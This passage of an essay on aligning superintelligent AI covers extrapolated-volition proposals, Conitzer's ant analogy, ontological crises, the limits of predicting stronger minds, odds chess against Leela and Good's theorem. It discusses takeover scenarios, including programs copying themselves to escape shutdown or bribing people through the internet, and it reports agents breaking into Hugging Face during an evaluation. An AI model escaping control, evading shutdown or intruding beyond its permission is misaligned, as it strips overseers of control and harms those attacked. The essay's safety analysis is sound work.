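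Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that people can agree on such a procedure while disagreeing about what it will find. Two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass would each object to an AI that assumed the other's figure, and neither would want it to use the average. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence.

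### Who judges the answer

Bostrom calls this whole approach *indirect normativity*. He argues that a superintelligence would probably know more than we do about most subjects, including what is good for us, so we should leave as much of the choice of values to it as possible. Haggstrom (2014) discusses an alternative in Bostrom's book called *moral rightness*, in which the AI works out what is morally right and does it. This is easier to state than Yudkowsky's proposal, but the planner has to accept whatever morality turns out to require, which may be terrible for her. Bostrom therefore also considers an AI that does what our extrapolated selves would want, as long as that is morally permissible.

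With either approach, someone has to decide whether to act on the result. Bostrom calls this step *ratification* and asks whether humans should review the AI's plans before it carries them out. Arbital shows why the choice is difficult by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence. If they had written in their own values, they would have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle. If they had used extrapolation and looked at the result first, the lack of glorious deaths might have horrified them into overruling the result. But if they hadn't looked, a fault in the procedure could have destroyed the world.

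Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. The abolitionists would welcome the end of slavery, but he thinks most of them would recoil from marriage between black and white people. As a compromise, he suggests a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the project. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it, and they may try only about three times, since anyone who keeps trying until he likes the outcome is choosing it himself.

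Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the futures the AI might produce are good, and that the judge rejects half of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones. He then approves 42 per cent of the futures, and about 95 per cent of those are good. But he stops the project the other 58 per cent of the time, and in more than two thirds of those cases he has rejected a good future because it shocked him. A stricter judge would catch more disasters but also reject more improvements that he could not appreciate.

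Arbital proposes another judge in case most people turn out to be selfish at heart and would happily permit the torture of artificial minds. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then extrapolates those of the people who contributed to the project, and lets the contributors' extrapolated selves vote yes or no on the first result. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out anyone whose extrapolated self would ignore other people if given the power, and holds a second vote. If that fails too, the AI shuts down. These judges would be harder to shock than an American of 1800. But anyone who suspects that the AI extrapolates people wrongly has the same reason to distrust the extrapolated judges.

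### Seven instructions from ants

A human being can't give an example of an option that no human could think of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gets round this by imagining ants that have somehow managed to make humans serve them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, writes short memoirs by these humans. He assumes that the humans do what the ants' form of alignment requires, so that its faults lie in what the ants ask for. The memoirs amount to seven instructions:

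1. Help us with the things we already do. The humans build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and when one strikes, they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse.
2. Get as much satisfaction as you can from killing anteaters. The humans breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants first, and nobody can explain to an ant what an anteater farm is.
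3. Study whatever you like, but help us only in the usual ways. The humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it.
4. Tell us things, but do not act. The humans can report where food and predators are. They cannot explain infection, so the fungus spreads.
5. Act on your own theories, but do only things that we would recognise. The humans turn infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal is too strange to count, and many colonies collapse anyway.
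6. Do what you like, but leave our anthills and our way of life as they are. The humans fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants can never leave Earth, even if they would have liked to.
7. Do what we would want if we understood what you understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council's decision is controversial, and the ants can't settle the matter.

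The more closely the ants limit the humans to what ants understand, the more ants die of the fungus. Conitzer doubts that the last instruction, which is the closest to Yudkowsky's proposal, has a definite meaning. An ant that understood relativity would be very different from the ants the Council is supposed to serve. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

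Unlike ants, people can formulate the last instruction, a difference the analogy leaves out. They can use general ideas such as "mistake" and "something I have not thought of" to tell a delegate what to do about options they cannot imagine. A delegate could also ask them how they want their wishes interpreted. This makes the instruction easier to give, but it does not let anyone check whether the Council has the right answer.

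Conitzer thinks the many researchers who work on methods like these may have a different kind of AI in mind, and doubts that they are simply confused. The AI might exceed us only a little, so that with enough effort and help we could still follow it. He finds this hard to believe, since humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and a century of quantum physics has not given people an intuitive grasp of it. He finds it more realistic that an AI could be far better than us at some things, such as designing a deadly organism, but understand less than we do about others. A third possibility is that the AI merely imitates people, but so fast and on such a scale that it endangers them.

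The AI might also be able to build a superintelligence without being one itself. It would then probably know almost as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence. Or it might far surpass us intellectually but have no experience of its own, like a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has never seen red. People might then be able to tell it something about being human that it could not work out for itself.

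Some of these possibilities make the planner's task much easier. An AI that only answers questions can save a person who is able to understand a fungus once someone explains it, but it could not save the ants. Conitzer also allows that some people may accept the losses in his memoirs. An AI limited to actions its overseers would recognise might still be very useful, as long as nobody needed a remedy the overseers would not recognise, as the ants needed an antifungal.

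### When the concepts in a goal are replaced

The Council had to decide what ants would want from spaceships, although no ant had ever ranked outcomes in terms of spaceships. A mind can face a similar question about its own goals when it gives up the concepts it used to state them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* is an agent's model of what the world contains and how it behaves.

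His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. Conitzer mentions that people may care about what happens to ghosts, and an AI that knows there are no ghosts then has to decide what would satisfy them.

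The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, because the agent keeps the same sensors whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate the readings instead. He proposes to translate the goal. If φ(*o*|*s*) is the probability that state *s* in the new model corresponds to state *o* in the old one, then

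$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\varphi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

A program chooses φ by searching for the translation that makes the two models' predictions agree most closely. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, translates that prediction back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations the two models predict.

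De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program found several translations that no small change would improve, and de Blanc kept the best from ten runs. That translation maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth cell to the old third. It maps the new middle cell about half to the old second cell and half to the old third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, as one would hope.

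The same translation would give an odder result if the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left. The fourth cell of the new corridor would then have a utility of 1 and the third only about 0.5, because the translation matches the old third cell to the one next to the right-hand end. The programmer might have meant the cell next to the end, or the cell three along from the left. Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old corridor, so the old goal does not determine which one the agent should follow.

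De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes, since an agent that serves human values may have to do the same.

*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, considers a mind that keeps making discoveries, including some that change how it thinks. People can use such a mind without understanding it, just as someone who knows nothing about pipes can learn that a plumber will fix a valve but can't soundproof a room. But if the plumber keeps learning, the customer's idea of what the plumber can do becomes outdated, and the customer may lack the concepts to notice.

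Benson-Tilsen allows that knowing what an agent wants would help an observer predict how it will use new ideas. If it wants only one thing, the observer can expect it to use every new idea to pursue that thing. But before a mind has settled on a fixed goal, what it understands and what it values may not be clearly separate, and new ideas may change both. An observer might not notice that its values had changed, because agents with very different final goals often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

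A cautious agent could keep judging outcomes by its old concepts, and act on a new theory only when the predicted result had a clear meaning in those concepts. This rule would have let the humans use the antifungal, because ants already care whether ants live. But the antifungal would also have effects that ants have no concepts for, and the agent would need some other way to decide whether those effects mattered.

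### Whether there is an answer to find

"The tallest person in Peru" picks someone out because people in Peru have definite heights. It is much less clear that "what I would want if I understood far more" picks out anything definite. This is the main objection to indirect specification, and it applies even if the delegate is perfectly obedient and never makes a mistake.

One reason for doubt is that people can learn the same things and end up with different values. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years to learn enough to design one. Yudkowsky grants that Fred could develop in different ways during those years, and that the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs. If each of them counts as "Fred with more knowledge", that phrase describes several people who disagree.

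The philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994 for theories that define a person's good by what she would want if fully informed. To compare two lives, she must know what each is like. If Paul is right, she can learn this about some lives only by living them, and one life may leave her unable to appreciate the other. Nobody could then be as fully informed as these theories require. Even if each person's extrapolated wishes were definite, people might still disagree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the main problems with Yudkowsky's proposal.

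Arbital replies that an AI can help people without a complete answer. If nearly everyone's extrapolated self would object to a machine that turned people into paperclips, but they disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. It can also help a person whose own preferences are incoherent. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions still benefits if the AI makes sure that nobody poisons the pizza.

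If a procedure found no agreement even about paperclips, Arbital would conclude that the designers had defined extrapolation badly and should try again. Doing this once or twice seems reasonable, but as Arbital admits, designers who kept discarding definitions until one looked right would probably end up with the first one whose faults they could not see.

Extrapolating a person less far also makes the answer more definite. Sobel also objects that a perfectly informed self might pity its ignorant original so much that it would recommend death. A commenter on Arbital takes up this objection and proposes extrapolating people only to knowledge and skills that they could gain themselves with enough time and resources. This keeps the adviser closer to the person it advises, but also keeps it from understanding anything that person could never learn.

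Conitzer points to a more ambitious reply. If *moral realism* is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong whatever anyone thinks, a superintelligence might discover them without working out what any ant or human would want. But he asks whether we would accept the answer if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. He also suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving every problem in philosophy. Computer scientists often settle for good approximations when they cannot solve a problem efficiently, and he thinks people working on alignment might do the same.

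Yudkowsky doubts that there is a grand theory of what matters to be discovered. He expects people to settle some questions by making a decision, and he wants the AI to leave their options open until they do. This gives up part of the original aim, because on those questions the AI protects people's ability to choose instead of telling them what they would want.

The objection therefore seems right about some goals and wrong about others. Yudkowsky notes that Fred may never have heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but he still would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, because that would destroy him and everything he cares about. Similarly, ants have no concept of a fungus, but they would fairly clearly want someone to stop it from wiping out their colonies. A planner's request that a delegate protect things she already values has a reasonably definite meaning, even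 if she can't conceive of the dangers or the means of protection. It is much harder to say what would make the Council right about whether ants want to travel at nearly the speed of light, because nothing ants now value bears on it. The music student hopes to acquire a value of this second kind, and there may be no fact about what she will come to love until she has done some of the listening.

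## What can be foreseen about a stronger mind, and whether planning against it is futile

Conitzer's ants can make at least one definite request, that the humans stop whatever is killing their colonies. Before relying on this request, they would want some idea of how the humans would respond. They would therefore have to predict something about a stronger mind without being able to follow its reasoning.

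### Deep Blue's next move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that one cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, but limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Even Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played chess better than they did.

They still knew that they had written it to choose positions likely to lead to a win, and they had reason to think it searched for them well. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the final result.

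Confidence in the result grows quickly as the gap between the players' ratings widens. Under the Elo formula, the stronger player's expected score is 64 per cent with a gap of 100 points, 91 per cent with 400 and 99 per cent with 800.

When the gap in skill is very large, the exact odds given by a rating formula mean little. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* calculates that its writer, who puts his own rating at about 1100, has a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen. He adds that his real chance against Carlsen would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When the calculated chance is that small, rare events unrelated to skill are the most likely cause of an upset.

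A person can give a probability to each possible move in a game and still have other beliefs about the game, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose a player facing Deep Blue gives every legal move a probability before each of its turns. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. She cannot work out who will win from her forecasts alone, because she cannot calculate where each move leads. Her confidence in Deep Blue comes from what she knows about its design and record.

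She also draws different conclusions from a surprising move depending on which program made it. If RandomBlue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, and she expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it must have rated that move above all the others, including the ones she thought best. It has probably found something she missed, so she expects to lose sooner. If Deep Blue were playing on her side, the same surprise would be good news.

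An observer can learn something even about a mind whose goals she does not know. Arbital gives the example of people who find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine is for, they could guess that the pipes are metal to keep their shape and that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and conclude that something very intelligent built it.

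### What the impossibility arguments rule out

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. The supposition is therefore false.

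The proof works only if the person can predict every decision. Someone might predict nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves, because it often has only one sensible way to recapture a piece. They could still play much worse than Deep Blue by getting the tenth wrong. Yampolskiy's definition allows for this. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, but accepts that their statistical forecasts may still be better than chance.

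The proof also does not account for how long a prediction takes. A reader of Arbital's page objects that anyone with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and find each of its moves. The objection is correct but rarely useful, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Running a second copy of the program on the same position would be more practical, so Arbital limits the principle to prediction without a machine's help. But testing a copy is informative only if the test resembles the real situation closely enough.

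Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. His proof does not support the claim of impossibility, because guaranteeing that an agent will never do a certain kind of thing does not require predicting what it will do instead. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could ensure that it never moved a bishop like a rook by having it choose only among legal moves. Whether anyone could get such a guarantee for a complicated program is a separate question, and undecidability theorems are also relevant to it.

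The proof does not rule out predicting a stronger mind's results or its limits. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom, who thought some things about a superintelligence could be predicted with reasonable confidence, such as that it would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some possible futures. Bostrom's prediction is riskier than Nielsen's approach because it assumes that the superintelligence would want to expand.

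The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar argument about history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper accepted that other social predictions are possible, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

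People can also foresee part of a discovery. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, whose atomic weight is 69.7. Mendeleev knew enough to recognise gallium as the metal he had predicted, although he did not know everything that chemists would learn about it.

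Popper's argument is about predicting one's own future knowledge. A teacher can often predict what a student will work out next week, though the student cannot. Similarly, a superintelligence might foresee human discoveries while people could not foresee the superintelligence's discoveries, and this advantage would make it a more dangerous opponent.

### The argument that planning is futile

Suppose that a stronger agent wants something its planner does not want. Then there seems to be a simple argument that the planner can do nothing about it:

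1. The stronger agent searches more options than the planner does, including some that the planner has never conceived.
2. The planner can block only the options she conceives.
3. One open option is enough for the stronger agent to get what it wants.
4. So whatever the planner does, the stronger agent will get what it wants.

The first premise is about *cognitive uncontainability*. In its weak form, the planner cannot imagine all the strategies an agent might use. In its strong form, the agent also knows facts that the planner lacks, and she could not recognise some of its winning strategies even if she saw them beforehand, just as the household could not recognise the air conditioner. The weak form does not require a stronger mind. Arbital points out that a program can be less capable than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that they find hard to explore.

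Yampolskiy quotes two arguments from Arbital for expecting the strong form. The first is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although people had the same kind of brain in both, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know every law that matters. But people understand some domains very well. For example, even an arbitrarily clever chemist should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

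*The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that AI will not stop at human ability, because computers have large advantages in speed and memory and people can redesign and enlarge them far more easily than brains. In the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year. MIRI also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for the same conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare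 says the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* tries to answer that question by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. Under this definition, anyone who builds something more intelligent than all humans has given up control. But the definition does not settle the question, because a machine could be better than everyone at science and engineering, and we would still not know whether it was "more intelligent" in this sense until we knew whether it would win.

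The essay's other argument is that small advantages add up. In its example, a team video game, an extra 1,500 rating points triples a player's odds of winning. A player 12,000 points above average would therefore have odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. This is a good reason to fear a consistently better opponent when both sides begin with the same resources, but the argument doesn't cover contests in which one side begins with nearly everything.

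### Blocking options nobody has thought of

The second premise is false as it stands, and tic-tac-toe is enough to show it. A person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, however intelligent the opponent, because she can find a safe answer to every possible move. In rock-paper-scissors she doesn't even have to examine the moves. If she chooses at random with equal chances, then whatever the opponent plays, her expected score is

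$$\tfrac13(+1)+\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac13(-1)=0.$$

She has neutralised every strategy in the game, including any she could never have invented, so cleverness doesn't help her opponent unless the opponent can see or influence how she chooses.

Games like these are closed only if the opponent can do nothing but make moves. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe program uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The program still cannot win on the board, but its environment includes more than the board.

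Outside games, a planner can sometimes block a whole class of options, including ones she has not thought of, by removing something they all need. For example, if a program runs on only one computer, switching that computer off stops all its plans. This fails if the program has already copied itself elsewhere, so the planner has to be right about what the options all need.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* argues that the laws of physics would constrain even a superintelligence, which would need a source of energy and could not build a heat engine that exceeded the known limit on efficiency. The essay therefore predicts that its inventions would look like better versions of ours. It would make paperclips, for example, much as people do, by choosing good equipment and cheap metal and putting factories near their materials. AlphaZero, a chess program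 that learned without studying human games, gives this view some support. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. It was also beatable, losing 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, another very strong chess program.

A reader of the essay replied that chess may be a misleading example. Superhuman ability is useless in tic-tac-toe, valuable in chess and more valuable in Go, so a superintelligence should surprise us more in richer domains. Physical limits also leave many outcomes possible. An air conditioner that cools a room and one that leaks poisonous gas both obey the laws of physics. A planner can infer from conservation of energy that a machine needs fuel, but not what the machine will do with it.

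Chaos sets another limit, this time on what the stronger agent itself can foresee. A system is *chaotic* if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If the first error is ε, the largest acceptable error is Δ and errors grow at the rate λ, then predictions remain useful for a time

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days to the forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A superintelligence would face the same limit.

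The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* asks how an agent could conquer the world if it cannot even predict next week's weather. One reader replies, rightly it seems, that the agent could choose a plan that works in any weather, as people do when they build roofs. It could also adjust its plan as events unfold instead of forecasting them all at the start. So chaos mainly protects those planning against the agent from schemes that depend on exact long-range forecasts.

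A stronger agent can also be worse than the planner at particular things. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has more pieces but cannot make use of them. Black can keep moving his king, and a person sees at once that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the game is drawn after fifty moves without progress. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* argues that, since Stockfish beats everyone despite such weaknesses, an AI would not need to surpass us at every task to defeat us. To exploit such a weakness, a planner would have to find it and then steer the contest towards it.

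### Chess without a queen

Even an agent that searches more options than the planner will lose if none of its options wins. The Intrinsic Perspective predicts that an ordinary chess player would crush a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. The essay also speculates that a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently at the strategy game StarCraft. It compares a lone AI facing humanity to a StarCraft player with a single drone on a map already covered by the opponent's bases.

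*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* estimates how much such a handicap would weaken AlphaZero. It assumes that AlphaZero is rated about 3500 and uses grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that each pawn is worth about 200 points. Losing the queen should then lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. By the Elo formula, a player 1,000 points weaker has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^2.5), or about 0.3 per cent.

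Since then, volunteers have adapted the open-source chess engine Leela to play with missing pieces, and Kaufman runs the adapted programs on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the two large sets of results below for games Leela played without a rook. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players of fast chess. He also reported a match with Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, in Restrepo's forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight.

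| Engine plays without | Time for each player | Opponent | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
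| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Queen | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Nakamura | Match drawn |
| Queen | 3 minutes | Ehlvest, rated 2532 | 3 wins, 1 loss |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

The forum estimate was badly wrong for fast games. Four games are too few to measure the odds precisely, and Ehlvest thought he had lost mainly because he moved too quickly. But the Leela Chess Zero project also reports that a player needs nearly the strength of an international master (a title below grandmaster that usually means a rating of about 2400) to break even in blitz against the engine without its queen. On that basis, a grandmaster rated 2500 would have an expected score of about 64 per cent instead of 99.7.

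The estimate may still be right for slow games. By the project's figures, the engine performs about 600 rating points better at blitz than at classical speed when it plays without a rook. If the same difference held without a queen, someone rated about 1800 would break even in a classical game and a 2500-rated grandmaster would score about 98 per cent. This calculation is rough because it applies a figure for games without a rook to games without a queen. It fits the experience of Kaufman, who at 78 writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that when the engine plays without its queen, he generally loses at blitz and generally wins when he has more time.

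The engine's developers got these results partly by training it on how people play. For the first year they mostly used an ordinary Leela network with a setting that made it avoid simple, drawish play. They then trained new networks on 100,000 or more games in which Leela, missing a piece, played against a network that imitated human players. The new networks were much stronger because they had learned which good moves people tend to overlook. The value of a queen therefore depends on how much time the weaker player has and how well the stronger player can anticipate the weaker one's habits, so a fixed value of 200 points a pawn leaves out both factors.

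The people who beat the engine also show how a weaker player can use an advantage. In Jerusalem, the winners simplified the position until they reached an endgame they knew how to win, while the engine played to keep the board complicated. A player who is ahead can exchange pieces to reduce the options a stronger opponent can search. But she has little room for error. Every winner in Jerusalem scored at least 97 per cent for move accuracy, and some players lost with more than 90 per cent.

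Time and practice also helped. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the engine scored over 86 per cent after 300 games against strong players, so the organisers allowed an extra second for each move. Even then, Xiong was the only player to win more games than he lost, and he had a losing record on his first day. He credited his earlier practice against the engine without its queen. Participants also found it fairly easy to draw, because the engine usually accepted a repetition of moves while it was far behind. Someone who only needs to avoid losing has an easier task than someone who needs to win. However, a planner who faces a superintelligence may not get the chance to recover from early losses, and the superintelligence would have no particular reason to accept a draw.

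### Whether one open option is enough

The third premise is plausible when options are independent. Suppose a stronger agent has 100 ways of getting what it wants, and the planner has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance that at least one remains open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Now suppose all 100 ways require the agent to get past the same barrier first, and the barrier has a 95 per cent chance of holding. The chance that any of them works is then at most 5 per cent, even if the planner has blocked nothing else. So the number of ways matters less than whether they share a requirement that the planner has correctly identified. The agent must also find the way that is open, and a failed attempt at another may warn the planner.

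The warning helps her only if she can learn from it faster than her opponent does. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who doubts the danger from AI, gave the example of emus that outmanoeuvred the Australian soldiers sent to kill them in the 1930s. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Cegłowski also pointed out that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, would have had trouble controlling a cat. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire someone to put the cat in its carrier.

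The comparison with chess is weakest here. A chess player who starts without a queen can get one only by promoting a pawn, but an agent in the real world can earn money and acquire allies. The StarCraft player who starts with one drone may soon have more. A planner who relies on a material advantage therefore has to prevent the other side from catching up, which is harder than starting ahead.

Planning against a stronger mind can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If preparation raises the planner's chance of keeping control from 2 to 10 per cent, she will probably still lose, but she has an excellent reason to prepare. Planning is futile only if nothing she does can change her chances. The argument for futility doesn't establish that, because a mind that can search more options doesn't necessarily have one that wins.

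### Which side the stronger mind is on

The futility argument also assumes that the planner and the stronger agent want different things. When they want the same thing, the reason to employ the agent is that it can find options the planner could not conceive of.

Let *q* be the chance that the agent shares the planner's aims, and *p* the chance that it achieves whatever it wants. In the simplest case, where an agent that does not share her aims opposes them outright and she gets her way only if it fails, her chance of success is

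$$qp+(1-q)(1-p).$$

If *q* is 0.9, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.99 raises her chance of success from 58 to about 89 per cent. If *q* is 0.3, the same increase lowers it from 46 to about 30 per cent. As *p* approaches 1, her chance approaches *q*, so it depends almost entirely on the agent's aims, and she needs to know almost nothing about its methods. Greater ability helps her here whenever *q* is above one half, but the threshold should be much higher if a hostile agent's success would be far worse than a friendly one's failure.

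Real cases are less clear-cut because a delegate may share most of a planner's aims but ignore one that matters. The household's stranger, for example, might want the room to be cool but not care about the gas.

The planner has some influence over *q*, because people design the other mind before it can act. Bostrom, in the comment that Yampolskiy quotes, argues that the people who create a superintelligence should be able to influence its values. Those values will largely determine what the world looks like afterwards, so one can predict a good deal by asking what the creators will value. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, write that we may be able to choose among consequences by choosing among designs. A chess player with this kind of influence would decide which pieces the engine has and which side it plays for, whereas the futility argument starts after those decisions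 have been made.

MIRI's *The Problem* predicts extinction if people build a superintelligence with methods like today's, but its last main point is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. MIRI therefore thinks it may be hopeless to plan against a hostile superintelligence that already exists, but not to plan before anyone has built one. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski also recommends giving the first such systems limited tasks instead of open-ended goals, and designing them so that people can survive some mistakes. It warns that commercial incentives may push developers the other way, since a system that can do more things is more profitable.

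The value of the first move depends on how well designers can foresee what they are making. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into the program. Current AI systems are trained instead, and their developers cannot simply inspect the finished system to learn what aims it has acquired. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended.

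The chess estimate is a milder warning of the same kind. A well-informed writer calculated that an engine playing without its queen could not threaten a grandmaster, and was wrong about fast games. Designers who limit a powerful system must similarly estimate how much each limit weakens it, and the system may later find uses for what they left it. The chess results suggest leaving a wide margin for error and keeping the pace slow enough for people to think.

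People may also give up their initial advantage voluntarily. Another reader of The Intrinsic Perspective doubts that a superintelligence would ever have to force its way out of confinement, and expects people to let it make their decisions because it makes better ones. Eventually they would depend on it as completely as they now depend on electricity. If its aims then turned out to differ from theirs, they would be at a severe disadvantage in opposing it.

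## When to hand a decision to a better-informed agent

People would be right to let a superintelligence make their decisions if it knew everything they know, wanted exactly what they want and reasoned well. The argument for this relies on a theorem about information.

### Free information

Two years after his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers a planner's expected utility. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

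If *e*<sub>k</sub> stands for the possible results of a test and *a* for the acts available, the theorem is

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)=\max_a EU(a).$$

On the left, the planner sees the result and picks the best act for it, while on the right she picks one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the result and pick that same act there too.

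Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent chance of having infection A and otherwise has infection B. Each infection needs its own drug, and the right drug is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Without a test, the doctor gives drug A, for an expected value of 6. If a free test is right 80 per cent of the time, following it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the test is right only 55 per cent of the time, infection A is still more likely even when the test indicates B, so the doctor gives drug A whatever the result, and the expected value stays at 6.

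*Free* must mean more than "without a fee". A buyer who has a house surveyed may learn something useful but may still end up worse off if the seller hears about the survey and raises the price. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and traces the problem to what the proof presupposes. Good also assumes that the planner updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule and then maximises expected utility.

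Now suppose the doctor cannot read the test but a colleague can. If he started with her probabilities, shares her aims and updates correctly, he will choose the drug she would have chosen if she could read the result. Letting him choose is therefore also worth 8, even though she doesn't understand the test. He may also know of a third drug she has never heard of. He will use it only when he expects it to do better than the other two, so if his judgement is sound, she can expect at least 8.

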